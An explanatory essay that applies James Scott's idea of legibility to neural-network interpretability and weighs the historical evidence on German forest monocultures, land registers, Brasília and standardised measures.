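# What Is Lost When Complex Systems Are Made Legible: Forests, Land, Cities and Neural Networks

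## What legibility means for states and for neural networks

Legibility is how easily an outside observer can read, count and compare the parts of a system using a chosen set of categories. The political scientist James C. Scott made the word a technical term in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), where it describes something governments need before they can tax, conscript or police a population. A tax office cannot easily work with hundreds of local landholding customs, so it needs a register that matches each plot to a taxpayer. Governments have often changed landholding itself to fit the register.

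Researchers who study artificial neural networks have a similar difficulty. A network contains a great many unlabelled numbers, and researchers want to know what they stand for, partly to check whether a system is safe to use. They can study a finished network, or they can train a network differently to make its insides readable. Training for readability changes the network, and the change might destroy something useful that nobody was measuring. Scott raises the same question about forests, villages and cities in his histories.

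Here, a vocabulary is the set of categories, concepts or features someone uses to describe a system, and the remainder is everything the system contains or does that the vocabulary does not express. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025), which applies Scott's idea to software, gives the example of a music streaming platform. The platform records some of what its users do, but whether a listener is working or spending time with friends is part of the remainder, because the platform has no way to record it.

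### Scott's account of the state

According to Scott, officials in premodern states knew very little about their subjects' wealth and harvests, where they lived, or even who they were. Officials gradually changed this with permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, land surveys and population registers. Scott compares the resulting records to abridged maps. They represented only the parts of society that interested officials, and nobody intended them to do more.

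Abridgement of this kind is harmless in itself, since any analysis leaves things out, but a state can also force a system to match its abridged description. A land survey made for tax purposes begins as a record of who holds what. Once courts and tax collectors treat its categories as law, people have to hold land in the way the survey describes. Scott's distinction between describing a system and remaking it to fit the description is the most useful part of his account for thinking about neural networks.

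Scott returned to the point in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound, using the French tax on doors and windows, which lasted from the 1790s until 1917. An assessor could estimate a house's size fairly well by walking around it and counting the openings. Peasants then built and renovated their houses with as few openings as possible. The treasury could recover the lost revenue by raising the rate per opening, but according to Scott, the harm to rural health went on for more than a century. The case illustrates how a measure can change the thing it measures, though the essay gives no figures for the harm.

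Remaking a system can also go well. Scott gives the short example of the modern beehive, which is far more legible than the old straw hive, with no obvious loss to the bees. In straw hives, bees arranged their brood and honey in patterns that varied from hive to hive, and taking the honey usually meant driving off the bees and often destroying the colony. The modern hive has a "queen excluder", which stops the queen from laying eggs above a certain level, so that the honey collects separately. The wax cells sit in vertical frames, nine or ten to a box, separated by gaps of exactly the width that bees leave open as passages. A beekeeper can inspect the colony, judge the honey by weight and take only as much as the bees can spare before winter.

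Scott accordingly does not argue that legibility leads to catastrophe by itself. A full disaster, in the book's argument, needs four elements together:

- the administrative ordering of nature and society, which makes large-scale redesign possible;
- a "high-modernist" ideology, Scott's name for an uncritical faith that experts can design social order from scientific principles;
- an authoritarian state that is willing to force the design through;
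- a civil society too weak to resist.

Administrative ordering alone is an everyday tool of government, and Scott credits it with making public-health measures and relief for the poor possible. His book therefore doesn't suggest that making a system easier to read always leads to disaster.

These elements explain how planners are able to impose their plans. Scott argues separately that the plans then fail because they depend on practical knowledge that they don't record. He calls this knowledge *mētis*, a Greek word for skill that comes only from experience. For example, a captain who can cross an ocean still hands over the ship near port to a harbour pilot who knows the local currents and sandbars.

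Scott's favorite evidence for this is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees follow every regulation exactly and do nothing more, and production slows drastically. In a long dispute at Caterpillar, the equipment manufacturer, workers returned to the procedures engineers had specified and dropped the faster methods they themselves had devised on the job. If the written procedures had captured everything that made the factory productive, following them would not have reduced output. Scott also describes two East German factories that met their production quotas only with the help of a mechanic who kept old machines running and a dealer who traded goods such as soap powder and wine for spare parts. Both held modest positions in the official hierarchy. A report comparing output with quotas would have shown the results of their work but not how the factories achieved them.

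Practical knowledge can still be written down. Scott retells a legend in which Squanto, a Native American, told European settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. A botanist could restate this advice in terms of soil temperature. A single calendar date in a farmer's almanac would not convey it, because the right date changes with latitude, altitude and distance from the sea. A description with a better vocabulary can therefore leave out less of what practitioners know.

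Legibility also depends on the reader. In *Legibility as a relationship*, MacIver (2020) criticises Scott for treating it as a property of a system rather than a relation between a system and someone trying to understand it. MacIver is right, though Scott was closer to this view than MacIver allows. Scott's book describes the tangled streets of Bruges in about 1500 as perfectly legible to people who grew up there and confusing to a visiting trader. The 2010 essay describes a small road between Durham and Guilford in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, because that is where it takes them. An ambulance dispatcher needs "Route 77", because several nearby towns have their own Durham Road. MacIver adds that the less powerful side has to adapt, so a merchant who deals with a government adopts the government's measures, while the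 government has little reason to learn the merchant's.

### Units, features and superposition

An artificial neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers that encode an image or a text, multiplies and adds them in stages, with a simple non-linear step between stages, and produces a prediction. Each number computed along the way is a unit. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the more common word "neuron" and calls a neuron's value on a given input its activation. Training adjusts the multipliers, or weights, to reduce the loss, a score of how far the network's predictions are from the right answers on a set of examples. The usual loss does not measure how readable the network is.

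A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a dog's snout in a picture or the fact that a text is in French. Some units each stand for one feature, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that such units seem rare in large language models. More often a feature corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern of activations across several units. Elhage and colleagues found "feature" hard to define and were reluctant to restrict it to properties that people understand, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised.

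Units and features come apart most clearly in superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, so that features share units. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. Two units have to store three features, the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. Each colour gets a direction, and the three directions point as far away from one another as a flat plane allows, at angles of 120°:

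- red is (1, 0);
- green is (−0.5, 0.87);
- blue is (−0.5, −0.87).

The network stores a mixture by multiplying each colour's direction by the amount of that colour and adding the results. A later stage reads a colour back by multiplying each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that colour's direction, adding the products and replacing a negative sum with zero.

| Colours present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Read back as red, green, blue |
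|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single colour perfectly. When two colours are present at full strength, it identifies both correctly but recovers each at half strength. Three at full strength cancel out, and no method of reading the activations could tell them from an empty input. Some partial mixtures are also indistinguishable. A dark red, with only one third of the full amount of red, produces the same two activations as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. Researchers call this overlap "interference". It does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. The activation of unit 1 depends on all three colours, so no single colour describes it.

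Networks can develop such arrangements without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two units. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, spread out like the points of a pentagon. The researchers thought it very unclear how far these toy results apply to real networks.

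A unit can respond to several features without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take two features, each with its own unit, and rotate the arrangement by 45°. Both units then respond to both features, but the features still do not interfere, and rotating back restores the original arrangement without loss. Rotation cannot separate the features in the colour example because there are three colours and only two units, so assigning one colour to each unit would mean losing the third.

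The same survey shows that what can be read from even a single unit depends on the reader's method. Suppose the unit goes to +1 when only one feature is present, to −1 when only the other is, and to 0 when both or neither are. A reader limited to a linear formula can account for at most half of the variation in each feature. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the other, a reader who can treat positive and negative values separately accounts for about 99%. Failing to find a feature therefore does not prove that the network lacks it, because the reader's method may be at fault.

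### Reading a network and training it to be readable

Reading after training means describing a finished network without changing it. A researcher might test whether some activation tracks a known property, or fit a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few entries from a learned dictionary of features. In Scott's terms, the description is a map that nobody has yet enforced, so it may be incomplete or wrong without affecting how the original network works.

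Legibility training adds a penalty, constraint or component intended to make a network's internals readable. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two approaches by whether the readable parts are part of the computation, so that altering them alters the output. In one example of legibility training, described in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the training objective pushes each unit towards detecting one thing. It succeeded for 78% of the values in one type of layer and 50% in another.

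*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a good reason to build human concepts into a network: methods that explain a finished model can succeed but carry no guarantee, because standard training aims at prediction and does nothing to tie the prediction to variables that a person can read. The drawback is that the human vocabulary then shapes the network. Gao and colleagues describe an "alignment tax", meaning that a network that must represent things in human concepts may be able to express less or may need more labelled data. They report that recent designs remain competitive on their tasks, which is evidence against a large loss of ability, at least of the kind those tasks measure.

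A loss of function is hidden when the measures used to judge a change do not detect it. Suppose a developer retrains the two-unit colour network with a penalty that forces each unit to carry one colour, and the network no longer represents blue. If the test images contain plenty of blue, accuracy falls and the developer can weigh the loss against the gain in readability. If the test images are nearly all red and green, accuracy holds, the readability score rises, and the change looks like a clear improvement.

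A more careful developer would think to test for blue because it has a name, but a feature without a name is harder to protect. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and conclude that existing human words are not enough to understand AI. They propose coining new words for machine concepts and teaching machines new words for human ones. As a first demonstration, they used one such word to control the length of a language model's answers. If that approach works widely, the remainder will shrink, as it does when a botanist replaces the almanac's date with a soil temperature. Until then, a developer who trains a network towards a fixed list of readable features chooses that list without knowing everything the network would otherwise have represented.

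Training toward a readable vocabulary might remove something useful that the vocabulary cannot express. The network might lose ordinary skill, and it might also lose safety-relevant structure, meaning internal structure that supports safe behaviour or lets people detect unsafe behaviour. To show that this happens, researchers would have to find structure that is useful in an ordinary network and missing from the readable one. They would also have to rule out that the readable network still performs the same function in some form its official vocabulary does not cover, as the East German factories did with their mechanics and dealers.

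## How German foresters remade forests to fit their measurements

*Seeing Like a State* begins with forestry in Prussia and Saxony, where officials developed a science of forest management between about 1765 and 1800. In Scott's parable for the rest of the book, foresters learned to measure a wood, then planted new woods that were easier to measure, and about a century later the trees grew badly. Other historians describe the measuring and replanting similarly. The poor growth is harder to establish, and growth records from Germany and elsewhere support only part of what Scott concludes from it.

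### From a revenue figure to a standard tree

German rulers wanted timber for ships and buildings, and firewood for their subjects, but they cared most about income. Scott, admitting to slight exaggeration, says the crown's interest in its forests came down to one number, the revenue from the timber it could extract each year. Grewe (2011), in *Woodlands*, finds the same motive across Europe, where financial crises usually set off the forest reforms and the new forest administrations usually answered to the ministry of finance.

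A revenue figure includes only what someone can sell, but villagers took much more from the forest. They used leaves as fodder and thatch, grazed cattle and pigs under the trees, and made medicines from bark and roots. A seventeenth-century encyclopedia that Scott quotes recommends elm wood for mill wheels, ship planks and coffins, and elm leaves for feeding cattle in winter and healing cuts. According to Grewe, farming uses of the forest mattered about as much as felling trees to country people in many regions.

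Under the older method, foresters divided a wood into as many equal plots as its trees took years to mature, and cut one plot a year. The plots held different amounts of good timber, so officials could not predict the income well. They also feared a wood shortage, which would hurt revenue and drive peasants to steal firewood. Radkau (1996), in *Wood and Forestry in German History*, lists the significance of these alarms as an open question in the field. Grewe thinks that rulers had an obvious interest in controlling a valuable resource, and that people really were overusing the woods.

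Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt at a more exact count of a forest's trees. Several assistants walked side by side through a carefully surveyed sample plot and marked every tree with a nail, using five colours for five sizes of tree. Each assistant started with a known number of nails of each colour, so the foresters could count the trees of each size by subtracting the nails left over. They had chosen a plot that was typical of the forest, so they could scale the count up to the whole forest and, at assumed prices, estimate its value.

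Mathematicians devised the *Normalbaum*, or standard tree, to convert a count of trees into a volume of wood. It was an imaginary tree that stood for every real one in its size class. They started from the formula for a cone, whose volume is a third of the area of its base times its height. A cone 30 metres tall and 40 centimetres across at the base holds about 1.26 cubic metres, so 60 trees of that shape would hold about 75. The mathematicians checked their results against the wood in sample trees, then drew up yield tables listing the volume to expect from trees of each size and age under specified growing conditions. With these tables and some field tests, a forester could closely estimate how much wood a forest held and how fast it was growing.

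### Planting forests to match the tables

The tables worked best for woods in which every tree resembled the standard tree, or Normalbaum, and few old woods were like that. Foresters, who had until then only described the forest, began to change it. They cleared the undergrowth, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large areas at the same time in straight rows. The historian Henry Lowood, whom Scott quotes, writes that such forests "transformed the Normalbaum from abstraction to reality".

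The old forests were about three-quarters broadleaf. In the new ones, Norway spruce or Scots pine was the main tree and often the only one. Foresters had first planted spruce to restore overcut mixed woods, but the first crop was so profitable that few went back to mixed planting.

The new forests were much easier to run. Inexperienced workers could follow a few standard rules, and merchants could buy logs of similar length and width. Foresters could also test the effect of fertiliser or weeding, because so much else in the stand was the same. Grewe adds that overuse showed at once in an even-aged stand, an advantage Scott does not mention. Gradual overuse had been very hard to prove in mixed woods with trees of every age, so the change helped foresters keep the harvest within what the forest grew.

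These changes hurt villagers. Dark conifer stands offered little grazing, and the authorities tried to stop people from collecting fodder and fallen leaves. Farmers who could afford to buy fodder, fertiliser and coal managed without the forest. Many poorer ones broke the forest laws because they had no choice, and the courts treated them as criminals. The foresters never gained full control, since people went on grazing animals and taking firewood in woods too large to police. In Grewe's account, the bans worked only once farmers had other sources of fuel and fertiliser.

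### A good first crop and a poorer second one

Scott calls the new forests a resounding success in the short run, which in forestry can mean many decades, since one rotation, the time from planting to felling, might take eighty years. The plantations reversed the decline in Germany's domestic wood supply and shortened the wait for a harvest. By the end of the nineteenth century, forestry schools in France and the United States were teaching German methods.

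Many pure stands grew excellently in the first generation but declined in the second, according to the forester Richard Plochmann, whom Scott cites as evidence. Plochmann wrote that pure spruce dropped "one or two site classes" over two or three generations, and he put the loss of production at 20 to 30 percent. Foresters use site classes to grade growing conditions, which they judge by the height of a stand at a given age, as *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014) explains. Scott instead describes them as grades of timber quality. Plochmann was therefore describing land that grew wood more slowly, and the wood itself may have been as good as before.

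Scott attributes the fast growth of the first spruce crop to the rich soil that the old mixed forest had slowly built up from leaves and dead wood, with the help of fungi, insects and larger animals. As the spruce drew on this soil, foresters removed undergrowth, fallen trees and dead standing trunks, partly for easier access and partly because tidiness had become the visible sign of good management. This material would have rotted into new soil, and it had also sheltered the animals that helped the soil form, so the second crop had to grow in poorer soil.

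Uniform stands were also easier to damage. Insects that feed on spruce found spruce everywhere and could multiply to epidemic numbers. A storm that fells the big old trees of one species usually spares its young trees and the big trees of other species, but an even-aged spruce stand contains neither. Scott compares the variety of a mixed forest to an insurance policy.

Because trees grow slowly, the people responsible did not see these effects. If a forester planted spruce in 1820 and the crop stood for eighty years, the second crop would be planted around 1900, long after that forester had retired or died. More years would pass before anyone could tell that the young trees were growing slowly. Until then, the yield figures would have shown only success. Plochmann put the delay at about a century.

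Foresters later tried to replace the missing parts of the forest one by one. They put up nesting boxes for birds that had lived in hollow trees, reintroduced several species of spider, and raised ant colonies that local schoolchildren tended. But they kept planting a single species of conifer, and Scott describes the results as mixed.

### How widespread the decline was

Plochmann's estimate is the only figure for lost growth in Scott's account, and the quoted passage does not give the number of stands or the area it covers. The best-known German evidence comes from the state forests of Saxony. In 1923, the forester Wiedemann reported that second- and third-generation spruce was growing poorly over significant areas and looked unhealthy. In *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, Evans writes that researchers variously blamed insect damage, air pollution, monoculture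 and intensive forestry in general. Evans concludes that much of the problem came from planting spruce on unsuitable sites. In *Evidence of productivity changes*, a later review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Evans adds that further investigations did not confirm an extensive problem.

Poor sites are not a full answer to Scott, because they don't explain why the first crop did well on the same land. In some of the Saxon cases, the first crop may have done well by using up a store of good soil.

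Plantations in other countries test this idea better, because researchers there compared successive crops on the same land. Such comparisons are rare. The FAO review found only four major studies, and it warns that people mostly began measuring where they already suspected a problem. Three of the plantations had these results:

| Plantation | Change from crop to crop | Factors the FAO review points to |
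|---|---|---|
| Radiata pine, South Australia | Second crop about 30% lower; later crops better than the first | Burning, loss of organic matter, weeds |
| Chinese fir, subtropical China | Second crop about 10% lower; third up to a further 40% lower | Removal or burning of plant matter, soil erosion |
| Patula pine, Swaziland, main soils | First and second crops similar; third 11% higher than the second | Felling waste left on the ground; some better planting stock |

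These results fit Scott's emphasis on litter and dead wood, since yields fell where growers burned or removed the plant matter. The South Australians reversed their losses without giving up monoculture, by keeping organic matter on the site, controlling weeds and planting better stock. The Swazi forest is also a monoculture, of about 62,000 hectares. Its yield fell between the first and second crops on a small area of phosphate-poor soil, but not between the second and third. But Swazi growers cut their pines after 15 to 17 years, so three crops there take less time than one crop of German spruce, and a slower loss of soil could still be under way.

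The longest growth records in Central Europe show little sign of a general decline. In *Changes of forest stands*, Pretzsch et al. (2014) studied 36 spruce and 22 beech plots, all pure and even-aged, in a network that foresters have measured since the 1870s. Compared with stands of the same age in 1960, spruce stands in 2000 were adding wood 10% faster and beech stands 30% faster. Pretzsch et al. report that researchers at first took such findings for exceptions, but that later work on individual trees, whole stands and national inventories confirmed them for many regions.

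Pretzsch and colleagues attribute the faster growth mainly to higher temperatures and longer growing seasons, and partly to extra nitrogen and carbon dioxide in the air. These better conditions might therefore be masking a loss of soil fertility. If worn-out soil cut growth by 20% while better conditions raised it by 25%, the second crop would grow as fast as the first.

The researchers also left out any plot hit by storms or bark beetles, which was reasonable in a study of undisturbed growth. Their records therefore cannot show how much damage came from storms and insects, two of the main dangers Scott sees in uniform forests.

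Volume can also be a misleading measure. Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2018), in *Wood density reduced while wood volume growth accelerated in Central European forests*, found that wood density had fallen significantly in spruce, pine, beech and oak. A cubic metre of timber now contains less wood by mass than it used to, which a table of volumes does not show. Density fell in the broadleaf trees too, so the finding is not evidence against conifers in particular. The yield tables are also outdated. In the 2014 study, growth rates and standing stocks after 1960 were 50 to 100% above the range in the standard tables, so a forester who thins a stand by the old figures may remove too many trees and lose some of the growth.

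Scott also says that German gained a new word, *Waldsterben* ("forest death"), for the worst cases of second-crop decline. The word is better known from the 1980s, when many people feared that acid rain would destroy whole forests. Faszination Forschung's *Study Highlights Forest Growth Trends* (2014), an article in a university research magazine, describes that alarm and reports that forests have instead been growing faster. Pretzsch and colleagues suggest that acid rain caused damage mainly on mountain tops and rarely reached the lowland forests where their plots lie. The alarm is therefore weak evidence about what spruce planting did to the soil.

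### What foresters knew, and what they gained

Grewe reports that in the nineteenth century many foresters, and some forestry authorities, already recognised the disadvantages of the new woods. Karl Gayer (1822–1907) argued for "mixed woodland", and others developed what they called near-natural silviculture. People who knew the forest well could see the problem before it appeared in the yield figures of a second crop. Monoculture therefore lasted only partly because of ignorance. It also lasted because spruce was very profitable at the time, while the warnings were about the next century.

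Foresters also had good reasons to plant conifers. Scott contrasts the plantations with a diverse old-growth forest, though he acknowledges that felling had badly degraded many of those forests by the late eighteenth century. According to Grewe, surveyors of the time often could not decide whether land was a very thin forest or a pasture with a few trees. Kuester (2013) notes in *Contemporary research in forest history in Germany* that spruce and other conifers grow faster than broadleaf trees even on poor, overexploited land. A good first crop therefore does not prove that the soil was rich.

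Keeping villagers out of the woods hurt them, but it probably helped the trees, because some of the village uses had worn out the soil. Farmers raked up fallen leaves to fertilise their fields, which removed the litter that Scott considers essential to the forest. The FAO review names the end of litter raking as one reason European forests now grow faster.

The wood supply also benefited. Forest cover in many European countries shrank for centuries before it began to recover. Hölzl and Oosthoek, in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, place the German states among the first to see this recovery, which often coincided with the arrival of state forestry. Industrialisation usually came at about the same time, so the recovery cannot be credited to forestry alone. Spruce has remained very productive. In the third national forest inventory, it covered 25% of Germany's forest area and supplied 52%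 of the timber over the previous decade, according to Bundeswaldinventur's *Quo vadis spruce*. Lorenz et al., at the Thünen Institute in Hamburg, warn that having fewer conifers will reduce timber production and, with it, the climate benefit of using wood instead of other materials.

### The dieback since 2018

Since 2018, German spruce has died on a scale that seems to confirm the old warnings. The state government (Freistaat Sachsen) reported that Saxony had not had a two-year summer drought like that of 2018 and 2019 since 1766. The forest soils stayed dry through the 2020 growing season. According to official statistics in Timber-Online's *83% of damaged wood but total logging slightly down* (2020), the volume of damaged timber across Germany rose from 31.9 million cubic metres in 2018 to 42.6 million in 2019. Damaged trees made up 83% of the spruce, fir and Douglas fir harvested in 2019.

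In the 2022 national inventory, spruce covered 2.3 million hectares and had fallen behind pine, at 2.4 million. Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) reports that the stock of spruce timber had shrunk by 17% in ten years, to just over a billion cubic metres. Neither figure measures the dieback alone, because foresters also fell spruce every year, and Bundeswaldinventur notes that governments were already paying to convert conifer forests to mixed or broadleaf ones before the drought.

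Drought is especially hard on spruce because its roots reach only 20 to 60 centimetres down, so the tree runs short of water once the topsoil dries out. Timber-Online's *Germany particularly at risk* (2020) also blames foresters for planting spruce outside its natural range, often using unsuitable planting stock after the Second World War, and setting the trees too close together. By the time the drought came, foresters had made spruce common in places where a severe drought could kill it.

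It is harder to say how much of the damage came from planting a single species. The early plantation foresters favoured pine as well as spruce, and the stock of pine grew by 24 million cubic metres over the same ten years, so a preference for conifers does not explain the losses by itself. Comparing spruce with broadleaf trees is also difficult. SMUL's *Waldzustandsbericht 2025* (2025), the Saxon environment ministry's report on the state of the forest, found that beech had reacted less strongly than other species to the dry years since 2018. The ministry attributes this to its sample, because most of the beech plots lie at middle elevations in the hills, where the drought was milder, and an unusually large share of the trees are young. A fair test would compare pure and mixed stands of spruce on similar sites in the same drought, which national totals cannot do.

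### How much of Scott's story holds up

The evidence does not show a general collapse in the second crop. Some spruce stands grew worse, especially on unsuitable land, and careless treatment of the soil has cut yields in several countries, but good management has reversed such losses within a monoculture. There is better support for the argument that uniform forests are fragile, because it fits the losses since 2018, although the climate and the choice of sites account for an unknown share of them.

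The losses to villagers are the best-supported part of the case. Scott and Grewe agree on them, and faster tree growth did nothing to offset them. Villagers protested these losses and went to court over them, but the accounts the state used to judge its forests did not include them.

The lost fodder and grazing also fit the idea of a hidden loss better than the poor timber yields do. The foresters' tables had no column for fodder or grazing, so those losses would never have appeared there. A decline in yield would appear eventually, even if it took a century, because the foresters measured yield.

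## Land registers and planned cities, and when legibility helped

European states' farmland registers left out grazing, as the foresters' tables did. A land register also has legal force, so people can lose the right to a use it leaves out. Scott makes a similar criticism of planned cities, with Brasília as a main example. But registers and standard measures have also helped people, and some of the evidence for the benefits is better than the evidence for the harm.

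### One plot, one owner, one tax bill

To make a cadastral map, surveyors draw every parcel of land in a district to scale and number it. A register matches each number to an owner, who owes the tax on that parcel. Scott notes that the map leaves the inside of each parcel blank. A buyer would care more about the soil and the distance to market than about exact dimensions, but such judgments invite fraud and soon go out of date. Tax officials added soil grades and average yields, though they tended to record only a field's main commercial use. A wheat field might also provide bedding straw, rabbits and mushrooms, which officials often knew but left out to keep the formula simple.

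The map was useful to outsiders, such as tax officials, land speculators and owners who rarely visited. In 1607, the English surveyor John Norden promised landowners that a map would let them see a whole manor from their chairs. Local people did not need the map, since they already knew who held the meadow by the river and what its hay was worth.

An invented village illustrates what happens to the uses that the map leaves out. Its customs come mostly from a hypothetical village that Scott based on practices in Southeast Asia. Every seven years, the village divides its cropland among families according to their size and number of able-bodied adults. The Hadi family currently grows rice on plot 17. The Sari family once planted a mango tree at the plot's edge, and people cross the plot to reach the river. In the third year of the cycle, a surveyor arrives, asks who farms plot 17 and writes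 down the Hadis. A new law gives registered owners full control of their land.

| Use of plot 17 | Under custom | Under the register |
|---|---|---|
| Growing the main crop | The Hadis, until the next sharing-out | The Hadis, who may also sell or bequeath the land |
| Gleaning and grazing after the harvest | Any village family | Only with the Hadis' permission |
| Planting a quick dry-season crop | Any village family | Only with the Hadis' permission |
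| Picking the mangoes | The Saris, though anyone may gather fallen fruit | The Hadis |
| Walking to the river | Anyone | Only with the Hadis' permission |
| Getting more land for a growing family | At the next sharing-out | By buying or renting it |

The register shows no loss, because plot 17 has the same area, crop and tax bill as before. The Hadis are better off, but a family with several goats and very little land is worse off, as is a couple who expected more land once their children were old enough to work.

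Real laws can be less harsh than this one, and many modern registers do record rights of way. Seasonal and shifting rights are harder to write down, because customs differ between villages and villagers keep adjusting them, for instance after a crop fails. When Napoleon's government was trying to agree on a national rural code, a French deputy named Lalouette proposed to collect the country's local practices, classify them and make them law. Practices differed even between neighbouring farms, so someone would have had to choose which version to record, and local notables were well placed to get their own version chosen. The plan also displeased officials who wanted one property system for the whole country. An earlier draft code would have abolished common pasture and free passage over other people's land, but many revolutionaries blocked it because they feared the power of large landowners.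 France never passed either proposal.

Custom could also be cruel. In a severe famine, Scott's imaginary village stops feeding childless women who married into it and expects them to go back to the villages they came from. Scott warns against romanticising customary systems, which usually favour some people by sex, status or family line.

### What registers changed in practice

The worst losses in Scott's account came under colonial rule. The "permanent settlement" in India turned the people who paid the land tax into full owners, who could sell the land or leave it to their heirs, and millions of cultivators, tenants and labourers lost their customary access to it. In Vietnam's Mekong Delta, clerks and interpreters who understood the French paperwork sometimes became landlords of whole villages, whose farmers had believed the land they cleared was free to take.

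Russian peasants had more success keeping their old system. A household might farm ten or fifteen narrow strips, spread over every kind of soil in the village, so that one local failure would not ruin it. Reformers wanted each household to have a single compact farm, which would be easier to tax and, they believed, more productive. Some peasants registered a consolidated farm on paper and went on farming their strips. But the state also did not know who could spare grain and animals, so its requisitions during the First World War ruined some farmers while others hoarded.

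These peasants changed the record but left their fields as they were. Under the door-and-window tax, French householders changed their houses to reduce the number of doors and windows. The treasury could see that it was losing revenue, but it could not have learned from the tax records that these changes were damaging people's health.

The French land register allows a better test than these examples, because surveyors took about four decades to cover the country and reached different districts at different times. *The Limits of Informational Capacity* (Degrave, 2024) uses these differences in timing to study 2,697 cantons (small administrative districts). The register was originally meant to make the land tax fairer. A progress report of 1817 found that some landowners paid as little as 2.4% in land tax while others in the same *département* paid 50%.

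Degrave found suggestive evidence that common land was more likely to be privatised after a survey, as Scott's account predicts, but the data cover only some *départements* and measure privatisation imprecisely. The state did not collect more land tax as the survey advanced, and if anything it collected less. Landowners had accepted the survey on the understanding that taxes would stay low.

The register brought some local gains. Cantons were 3.6% more likely to adopt a public works project five years after a survey by the central government, probably because engineers now had a reliable map. Communes surveyed before 1821, when the central government ran the process, were by 1881 collecting about 3.5% more tax per person than nearby communes surveyed later, when landowners had more say. Degrave found no clear effect on town growth, banking or farm productivity, and concludes in the version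 published in 2026 that the register failed as a broad fiscal reform but arguably extended the state's reach locally. The study therefore gives some support to Scott's claim about common land, and less to the idea that a land register makes a state much more powerful.

### Brasília and the people its plan left out

In the late 1950s, President Juscelino Kubitschek had a new capital, Brasília, built on empty land nearly 1,000 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro. Lúcio Costa drew up the layout and Oscar Niemeyer designed the main buildings. Both followed the architect Le Corbusier and the movement around him, who wanted each activity to have its own zone. So the city has separate areas for housing, work, recreation and government, with fast roads between them.

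The housing came in standard blocks called *superquadras*, each with about 360 apartments and 1,500 to 2,500 residents. Every *superquadra* had its own nursery and elementary school, and each group of four shared a secondary school, a cinema, a social club, sports facilities and shops. The planners provided 25 square metres of green space per resident. They wanted to get rid of slums, disease and traffic jams, and to give everyone similar housing whatever their rank. Scott calls the result rational, healthy and rather egalitarian.

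Brasília also lacked the kind of streets Brazilians were used to. In older cities, people met friends, played cards, shopped and held processions in the street and the square, and "I'm going to the street" meant going downtown. Brasília had roads for cars and one enormous ceremonial plaza with nothing to do in it. Scott relies here on the anthropologist James Holston, who studied daily life in the city. Residents told Holston that Brasília lacked street corners, and the first generation invented a mock illness, *brasilite*, to describe how living there made them feel. When Holston asked a class of nine-year-olds to draw a home, every child drew a detached house with a pitched roof, though most lived in apartment blocks.

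This is good evidence of what residents missed, but it does not show that they were worse off overall than people in Rio or São Paulo. The first arrivals had only recently left those cities, and Scott admits that residents had had little time to adapt Brasília to their own habits. Some of what they missed, such as flirting and chance conversations, would be hard for any planner to count.

The population figures are stronger evidence against the plan. More than 60,000 labourers came to build Brasília, and the planners assumed that they would leave once it was finished. The labourers quickly outgrew their temporary camp, the Free City, so they built houses on nearby land without permission and organised to demand legal title and public services. By 1980, according to Scott, 75% of the population lived in settlements that the planners had not anticipated, while the planned city held less than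 half of the 557,000 people intended for it.

Scott concludes that the orderly centre depended on the disorderly edge, where many of the city's workers lived. The settlements met a need that the city's plan left out, much as a neural network trained to use named concepts can pass extra information through them, which researchers call leakage. Anyone judging Brasília by its planned districts would have missed most of the city. But the figures don't show that zoning caused the settlements. Poor migrants also built their own neighbourhoods around Brazilian cities without this kind of plan, and a less rigid plan might also have failed to house the workers who built Brasília.

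### What people gained from legibility

Scott also describes a simplification that ordinary people demanded. Before the French Revolution, units of measurement varied from district to district, and landlords took advantage of this. A lord who insisted on heaped bushels instead of level ones could raise grain rents by 25%. One bushel used for feudal rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. Villagers understood the local bushel but had no outside standard to appeal to when the lord changed it. In petitions written just before the Revolution, commoners consistently asked for equal measures, while the clergy and nobles did not raise the subject. One petition from Brittany asked for "one king, one law, one weight, and one measure".

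Scott credits administrative simplifications with supporting citizenship as well as relief for the poor. A state cannot easily pay someone a pension without records of their age and identity, though it could use the same records to round up a minority.

Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, found a way to measure this connection. People who deal regularly with schools, courts and welfare offices usually know their exact age. Where such contact is rare, many people guess, and guesses tend to fall on round numbers. A census in which far more people claim to be 40 than 39 or 41 therefore suggests that the state plays little part in their lives. Lee and Zhang applied this test to more than 75 countries between 1950 and 2012. Countries where people reported their ages more accurately were less likely to enter a civil war, even after accounting for economic conditions. The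 test measures contact with the state, which need not mean obedience, since, as Lee and Zhang point out, Italians who cheat on official forms are still dealing with the state.

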